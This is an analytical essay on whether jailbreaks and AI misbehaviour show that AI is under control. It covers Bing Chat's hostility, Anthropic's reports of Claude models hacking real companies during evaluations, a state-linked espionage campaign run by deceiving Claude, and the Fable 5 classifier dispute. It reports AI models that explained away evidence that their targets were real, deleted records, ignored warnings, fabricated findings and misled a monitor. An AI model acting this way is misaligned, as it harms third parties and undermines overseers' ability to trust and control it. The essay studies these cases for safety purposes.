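
In February 2023, Microsoft gave people on a waiting list access to Bing Chat, a finished product, and it was hostile to some users who had not asked it to be. The programmer Simon Willison collected some early examples. In one, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would be released in December 2022, though it also said the current date was 12 February 2023. It became hostile as the user tried to correct it.

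In another case, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, Bing told a user who had published its rules that those rules were more important than not harming him. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gathered examples like these in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and thought them "definitely worse" than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen. He worried that a larger underlying model might have made such behaviour harder to train out.

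Some participants in the forum debates that followed did not accept the distinction. One held that getting ChatGPT to explain a bomb was misuse, because a clever user had engineered the response, and compared the model to a grandmother tricked by a con artist. Another agreed but made an exception for Bing, arguing that nobody had designed the prompts to make it hostile and that its hostility served neither Microsoft nor the user. A third preferred to ask how much provocation a model needed before it misbehaved, since we call a person violent if mild insults are enough to start a fight.

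These criteria give mostly the same answer for the *Avatar* conversation, where the user wanted a cinema listing and got an argument without any special effort. They are harder to apply to people who had read that Bing was unstable and spent an evening trying to provoke an outburst they could post, because those people, in a way, got what they wanted. The published examples also make outbursts look more common than they were. A sceptic guessed that most of Bing's unwanted behaviour consisted of inventing sources, which people don't bother to share. Others replied that ChatGPT also invented sources but was very hard to push into threatening anyone, and that a company would mind threats to its customers much more.

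One commenter suggested that the difference arose because Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the human-feedback training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more work. If Microsoft did skip that training, Bing is weak evidence that developers can't control such models, because the training is one of the main methods for controlling them.

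*This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an earlier complaint of this type, posted on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user in India had tried to give Bing feedback, and it had replied that it did not want any. Yet a Microsoft manager said the following February that the chatbot had been running in several markets for a year without such complaints. Pope's picture of control depends on people noticing bad behaviour and correcting it, but here the behaviour was visible for months before Microsoft did much about it.

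### Four tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from that year in which Claude models, without being jailbroken, entered the systems of real companies or other outsiders during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as it normally does for these tests.

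| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
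| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after a search of 141,006 test runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and judged the behaviour misaligned. It attributed the behaviour to the models' tendency to read the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and to their recklessness in pursuing it.

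The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

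The model's beliefs are harder to determine. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt. Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote plainly that the company and its users were real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to attack them. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the model's rate of further action from about 69% to 23%. A firmer note from the operator stopped it completely.

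Anthropic was judging its own models, though its second assessment was harsher than its first, and it has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so that incident can't be explained by the model believing it was offline.

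Anthropic built an imitation of the exercise and ran it 150 times to find out whether newer models would behave better. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably too high, because the program running the test was meant to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true this time.

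Anthropic attributes part of the difference to a training choice that it now calls a mistake. It had prepared impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up, but left them out of the final Mythos 5. Employees had found the version without them more usable. In a separate test modelled on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the imitation site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. As with the insecure code, training a model to misbehave in one way also led to much more serious misbehavior.

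### Obedient, but to what?

An optimist could describe the four Claude models as too obedient. People had told them to break into something, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide their actions. Judging by their behaviour, at least two would have stopped if they could. The early Opus 4.6 broke its target by accident and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command to exit did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working exit, the model always left within four turns of losing its target.

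These models were therefore controllable in Pope's sense, since a sentence from the right person would often have stopped them. No such person was present during runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The research model did stop by itself when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within n stretches would be

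1 − 0.945^n

This probability exceeds one half only at the thirteenth stretch, after about 130 actions against a stranger's computers. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

A person's instruction also quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message into Mythos 5's run telling it to leave alone any system that its task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read this message, 55% when it had done one turn of its own work since, and 40% after three turns. Pope assumed that a model follows whichever technique came last, and that a person is behind each one. In this experiment, the model itself wrote the later text that weakened the instruction.

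This evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim that jailbreaks are a form of control. A user who talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden is steering it, and Betley and colleagues' comparison gives a good reason to distinguish that from malicious behavior that nobody requested. But the optimists can't conclude from that claim that AI is under control, because the failures that would count against this conclusion happen in conversations and test runs where nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

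Their plan for keeping control as models improve relies on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and those monitors can be misled. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it had also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

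## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: jailbreaks as misuse

In September 2025, Anthropic found that people were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. They had chosen the victims, intended the harm and deceived the model into helping. Claude models also attacked real organisations in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed a year later, but nobody had intended those attacks. If jailbreaks are a problem of misuse, as Pope and Belrose argue, the 2025 campaign should be one of the best cases for their view.

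### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

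The attackers worked through Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude can run commands and operate other software. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers misled it about who they were and why they were asking. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from examining a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

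Anthropic detected the attack because of its duration and high volume. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that flag malicious hacking. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it caught the attackers.

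### How far to trust the account

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and security researchers complained that they could check very little of it. Reports of this kind usually include "indicators of compromise", technical traces that help other organisations look for the same intruders, but Anthropic published none. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had shared them privately with firms and laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in.

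Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so each company had something to gain from its view. The accusation doesn't show that any specific claim in Anthropic's paper is wrong.

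The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and said the attackers worked nine to six, took weekends off and apparently paused for a Chinese holiday. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, lists a "likely China nexus", but it follows Anthropic's account so closely that it adds little independent support.

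Anthropic also overstated some details in the plain-language summary it published with the report. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary also attributes 80% to 90% of "the campaign" to AI, but in the full report that figure covers only tactical work.

### How much control did the attackers have?

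The term "tactical work" excludes much of what people did. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that ran Claude, which people had to do. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. After surveying a target, Claude waited for a person to review the results before going further. Klein thought the same job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous", which seems a fair description.

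The attackers therefore had the kind of control a manager has. They set the goal, and Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. Between those decisions Claude chose its own next steps, making several requests per second, too fast for anyone to check each one. GTG-1002 still had much more control over Claude than Walker had over DAN, because it gave Claude a definite job and could stop it at each stage.

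The attackers' control depended on accurate reports, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some login details it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. An operator who approves the next stage because of an invented password is still making the decision, but with bad information. The attackers had to check what Claude told them, which used up some of the time Claude had saved them.

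Nobody asked for these fabrications, so they are another exception to the claim that somebody is always steering the model. They are also poor evidence that Claude was resisting the attackers. Models make things up for honest users too, and Anthropic treats these errors as ordinary hallucination, though deliberate sabotage is possible in principle.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Alternatively, the jailbreak itself may have made Claude less competent. If jailbroken models generally did poor work, misuse would be less worrying, and for a while the evidence suggested that they did.

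Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that researchers had often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if the answer was nonsense. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms rate how specific and convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. The researchers tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. Only two averaged more than 0.5 against GPT-4o. But an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low scores of most jailbreaks offered little protection against a persistent attacker.

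Low scores could mean that the model was still partly refusing, so Souly and colleagues tested ability separately. They applied the jailbreaks to a model with no refusal training, and to GPT-4o on harmless exam questions that it would answer anyway. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

The usefulness of a dangerous answer is hard to measure, because few people are qualified to mark it and researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. Some models learned to decline mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded sums to sound sinister, for instance by having it add up bombs. They then jailbroke the models and calculated

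jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. With a tax of 91%, the worst result for that model in one set-up, it would solve only about 8%.

The loss in performance varied enormously between jailbreaks. Some barely affected the model, and how well a jailbreak prevented refusals did not predict how much performance the model lost. Larger Llama models did not lose less than smaller ones. A year later, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude family and did find a difference between weaker and stronger models.

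| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy or performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Mathematics | Up to 92% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reworded mathematics | Up to 26% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biology | 33.1% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Biology | 7.7% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 without refusals | Task for an agent | About 40% on average |

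The first two figures are the worst cases and the others are averages, so the rows aren't directly comparable between studies. Within the 2026 study, the trend is bad for defenders. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five biology tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, and the strongest attack in the study lowered its performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing performance when arguing that a model is safe to release.

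The last row is the closest to what GTG-1002 was doing, since an agent has to carry out a long series of steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. But it comes from a preliminary experiment with only some of the jailbreaks, and it doesn't show that jailbreaking caused Claude to make things up in the espionage campaign. Testing that would require giving the same model the same work for an honest customer and counting how often it made things up.

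### Should the model be the defence at all?

Two years before the campaign, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that people were worrying about jailbreaks for the wrong reason. They used "model alignment" to mean methods that change how the model itself behaves, mainly training on human feedback.

They thought this training had served its proper purpose very well. Earlier chatbots could produce offensive text without provocation, and Meta withdrew one, Galactica, within days of releasing it in November 2022. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks later, and users generally had to trick it to get such text. Refusals also discourage casual misuse, such as a teenager generating abusive messages, because most people use a finished product and won't bother to modify a model.

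They considered the training pointless against determined people. A government can build its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from a model whose weights are public. Models without refusals will therefore exist whatever any one developer does, so society should protect what attackers would target with them, such as software and social media. On this view, a jailbreak by a skilled attacker is no great loss, because nobody should have been relying on refusals to stop them.

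The campaign supports much of this. Claude's refusal training failed against a well-resourced group with a false story, and Anthropic caught the group by monitoring its accounts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He meant this as a criticism of Anthropic's report, but it also suggests that ordinary security at the target organisations could have stopped some of the attacks. It may have done, since most of the roughly 30 targets have no confirmed breach, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were well defended, Claude made mistakes, or the bans came in time.

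The case fits less well in two respects. First, Narayanan and colleagues expected a government to use its own model, but this group used an American company's. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found that so odd that she suspected the attackers of wanting to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the alternatives. Second, if that is right, a refusal would have made the attackers' work harder even though they had other models to turn to.

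The other difficulty is that Anthropic could watch these accounts only because Claude ran on its servers. If the group had run a model with public weights on its own machines, no developer would have been watching, and the targets' own security would have been the only defence. The defence that worked here was outside the model, but it would still be missing in the world that the three authors told people to prepare for.

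Refusals can also help the monitoring. Suppose that a company has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt to get past a refusal, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker makes n attempts without being noticed is then

0.99^n

If a developer has a 1% chance of noticing each jailbreak attempt, an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt goes unnoticed 99% of the time, but one who needs 300 attempts goes unnoticed only about 5% of the time. The 1% is an invented figure, but a model that is harder to jailbreak should give any developer who monitors it more chances to catch the attacker. Narayanan and colleagues say that alignment strengthens other defences, and although they have casual misusers in mind, the same reasoning applies to spies.

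The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection is more important than prevention. That seems right for this campaign, which would probably have continued for months without detection. But a handful of organisations had already lost control of their systems before the campaign was detected. Detecting misuse afterwards would be much less useful where a single success could be catastrophic, as with help to build a weapon.

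### Would sturdier values have made Claude refuse?

Companies hire people to try to break into their systems, and a model that refused all such work would be useless for this. Whether the work is legal depends on the company's permission, which the model usually can't see. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this point with phishing emails. The text of a phishing email can be an ordinary request to open an attachment before a deadline, with the malicious part in the attachment, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

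On this argument, better values would not have been enough, because Claude could have cared a great deal about not harming anyone and still have helped if it believed that the targets had agreed to a test. Some commenters defended jailbroken models in general on similar grounds, saying that a deceived model may keep its values. Anthropic was better placed to judge because it could look at many requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that an analyst reviewing an account would have this advantage, with hundreds of queries to go on and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent.

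But the attackers' story should have become harder to believe as the work went on. Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A security tester needs to show a client that an intruder could reach its data, but has little reason to rank that data by its usefulness to a spy. A careful human tester would surely have asked about the ranking, and might have wanted to see a signed contract before starting. Claude could not have known the truth, but by then it had enough information to be suspicious.

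Besides lacking information, Claude may have explained away evidence it did have while working for GTG-1002, as Mythos 5 did in the later cybersecurity tests. Nobody has published the records that would show whether it did. If Claude did, a stronger disposition to stop and check would have helped, though probably only after the first intrusions.

This is a reason to want both kinds of defence. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. A model can detect that a particular request doesn't fit the user's cover story, but it can't detect that the same people are using that story for 30 organisations unless it has access to all of those cases.

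### Misuse and misalignment share most of their defences

Narayanan and colleagues address "rogue AI" in a footnote, where they see no reason to expect that an AI acting on its own will ever be more capable than malicious people using AI. They argue that society will have to prepare for those people first, and that since model alignment can't stop them, whether it would stop a rogue AI is "moot". They assume that defences built against people would also work against an AI acting on its own.

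In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024), who was then drawing on research done at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that while AI systems are tools, it is easy to tell a person doing harm with one from a system doing harm by itself. Once they are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to go away and do something, so the two cases look the same "except for the very first bit", when the person gives the instruction.

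Ngo matched up the technical work on each side:

- Developers worried about misalignment want to monitor what the AI does, and those worried about misuse want to monitor what users do with it. Much of the equipment is the same.
- An AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to do otherwise resembles one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. In both cases researchers are looking for rare inputs that drastically change its behaviour.
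- If one AI sends another a message that makes it do something harmful, this is the same technical problem as a jailbreak, with an AI as the author.

The espionage campaign is a good example of what Ngo meant. Claude broke into systems for hours at a time with no person directing each step. A target organisation would have seen much the same thing if the model had started the attack by itself, and would have needed the same defences. A model's own explanations can also mislead its monitor, as Mythos 5's did, so a monitor that judges actions without trusting the explanations given for them would be useful whether a false explanation came from a spy or from the model.

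Ngo's argument makes the label "misuse" less useful to Pope and Belrose. They may be right that GTG-1002's jailbreak is no evidence of an AI with plans of its own, but it can still show how well a developer's defences would cope with such an AI. They could reply that the "very first bit" is what they are arguing about, since someone estimating the risk of an AI revolt wants to know how often an AI would start such an operation unprompted. That reply is fair, and the campaign gives no evidence of how often this would happen.

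David Krueger objects to the usual categories for a different reason in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. "Misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. Krueger is more worried about somewhat selfish people who accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. GTG-1002 is an unusually clear case of misuse because its members intended the break-ins. A company that rushed out an unsafe model to beat a competitor would be harder to classify.

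Ngo goes further and suggests treating the people and the AIs in such an operation as one "misaligned coalition", a group trying to grab power illegitimately. On this view, defenders mostly don't need to know which members were in charge. That works for detecting an attack and limiting the damage, but less well for deciding what to do next. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, which makes sense if they caused the trouble. If Claude had started the break-ins itself, closing one customer's account would have left the same model running for all the others.

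## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: control added outside the model

In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, and the company switched it off for every customer worldwide. The model came back on 1 July with a new filter around it. In its account of the fix, Anthropic mentions no change to the model itself.

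### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

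To prepare for jailbreaks, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that one part of this effort, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

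Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about the model. According to press reports collected in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 should have withheld. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

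The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Sacks also denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

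Whether Anthropic could provide a "fix" depends on what the word meant. It could block one technique, and eventually did. But it had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so if the government wanted a guarantee that nobody would get round the safeguards, no company could have provided it.

The government treated Fable 5 differently from its rivals because it saw a greater risk in the model. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk, because none exceeded the level of ability that Mythos had reached. On this reasoning, a small hole in Fable's safeguards was more worrying than a large one in a rival's, because it could expose greater abilities. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had.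 Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

Over the following weekend, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the ban, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in a letter that let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

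### What Anthropic first left out

Anthropic published its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the evening of the shutdown. The statement described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

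The later account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its omission from the first account is significant, because showing how to exploit a flaw is a step closer to an attack than finding it. If the report that Anthropic had read by 12 June was Amazon's, the company could have mentioned the code then.

The description of the flaws as "previously known" also needs qualifying. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic privately shared the report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves.

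The later account strengthens Anthropic's case on the main point. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they are not independent confirmation, but other companies could easily check them.

Anthropic's tone also changed. On 12 June, it called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. By 30 June, it was saying that it had worked closely with the government, and it had agreed to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, though it still considered that behaviour routine defensive work.

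### How the guard works

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads a request or an answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Fable 5 has other protections, including refusal training and later analysis of how customers use the model, but Anthropic describes the classifiers as particularly important. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which can do less damage, to answer instead.

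Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests in this margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating. In early use, at least 95% of sessions ran without any handover to Opus 4.8.

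Some of that frustration is unavoidable, because attacks are rare. Let r be the fraction of requests that are harmful, h the fraction of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and f the fraction of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Then the chance that a blocked request was really harmful is

r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier is fairly accurate, blocking 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It would still block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Widening the margin would block slightly more of the harmful requests but many more of the harmless ones.

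The fix for Amazon's technique was another classifier, trained on the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield some information but too little to help an attacker. It also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* calls the fix a single filter tuned to block one technique. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

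The 99% figure covers only that technique. Even with that technique, a persistent user could keep trying, so the remaining protection comes from noticing the attempts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits hurts its standing with customers.

### Control without better values

In Amazon's tests, the researchers controlled the model and got what they wanted after some manual work. It is harder to tell whether the model's trained values held, because they may have had little to do with the original refusal. Moussouris writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security problems, and she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. Since Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model, the refusal probably came from the safeguards that Anthropic had added to Fable. If so, the jailbreak bypassed those safeguards, and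 the underlying model would have complied without them.

The repair gives some support to Pope and Belrose's argument. Within three weeks, the developer largely regained control over one behaviour without having to work out what the model valued. If control means the chance, 1 − p(E), that a user fails to get a forbidden answer, a filter counts as much as the model's own refusal.

But their optimism relies mainly on training, which is a different kind of control. Anthropic's most important defence for Fable 5 assumes that the dispositions a model learns in training will sometimes fail. Training may still have given the model good dispositions, but this defence is not evidence that it did.

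The episode gives the critics little support either. Sam Marks counted a successful jailbreak as a failure of alignment, but here the model agreed to repair faulty code, which most people would want a well-aligned model to do. If there was a failure, it was in what Anthropic had chosen to restrict and in how accurately the classifiers detected it.

An external control also works only on the routes where someone has installed it. Customers could reach Fable 5's underlying model only through the classifiers, but Anthropic had switched off its safeguards against hacking in the test where Mythos 5 attacked real systems. A filter on the public product doesn't cover the developer's own use of a model, which matters at least as much as public use to anyone worried about misalignment.

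The same kind of filter could still help against a misaligned model if the developer applied it everywhere. A classifier that recognises malicious software can flag it whether a spy asked for it or the model started writing it unprompted. Richard Ngo pointed out this overlap between misuse and misalignment.

### The same request as defence and as misuse

Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Moussouris argues that the second request was not a jailbreak. In her view, finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the everyday work of defending software, and the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She concludes that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

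Suppose a hospital programmer asks a model to fix the program that stores patient records. The model finds a flaw, corrects it and writes a test to confirm the correction. A useful test must fail on the old version, so it may also show how to trigger the flaw. If the program is open source, a criminal can send the model the same file and request, receive the same test and look for hospitals that haven't installed the correction.

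Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", demonstrations that a flaw is real, which security teams also use to understand and repair flaws. The model is equally obedient whether the person asking wants to exploit a flaw or repair it, and the classifier can't detect that intention, which is the only difference between the two cases.

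After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish. The parts of the disputed request fall into three of them.

| Category | What the classifiers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow | Fixing simple or already identified flaws |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction for safety | Finding flaws that other tools can find |
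| High-risk dual use | Block | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other models can't |
| Prohibited | Block | Writing ransomware |

By this list, the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report looks like high-risk material, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the whole report as routine defensive work. Anthropic could reply that a demonstration any current model can write hardly needs guarding, but the list classes exploit writing as high-risk without that exception.

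Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses in this category differ mainly in who is doing the work and with whose permission. It therefore plans to block such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Mythos 5 is an early version of that solution. Its users get the same model with fewer filters because Anthropic knows who they are. This approach no longer relies on inferring intentions from text, but it excludes honest defenders who aren't on the list. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding defenders back while their adversaries carried on.

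Anthropic showed that it could block the technique, but the filter now flags harmless coding requests more often, which is the damage she had predicted.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

When the government acted, no agreed standard existed for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

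- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

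Capability gain can be written roughly as

gain = max(0, J − A)

where J is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and A is the most they could do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak, with the same output, would score 0.

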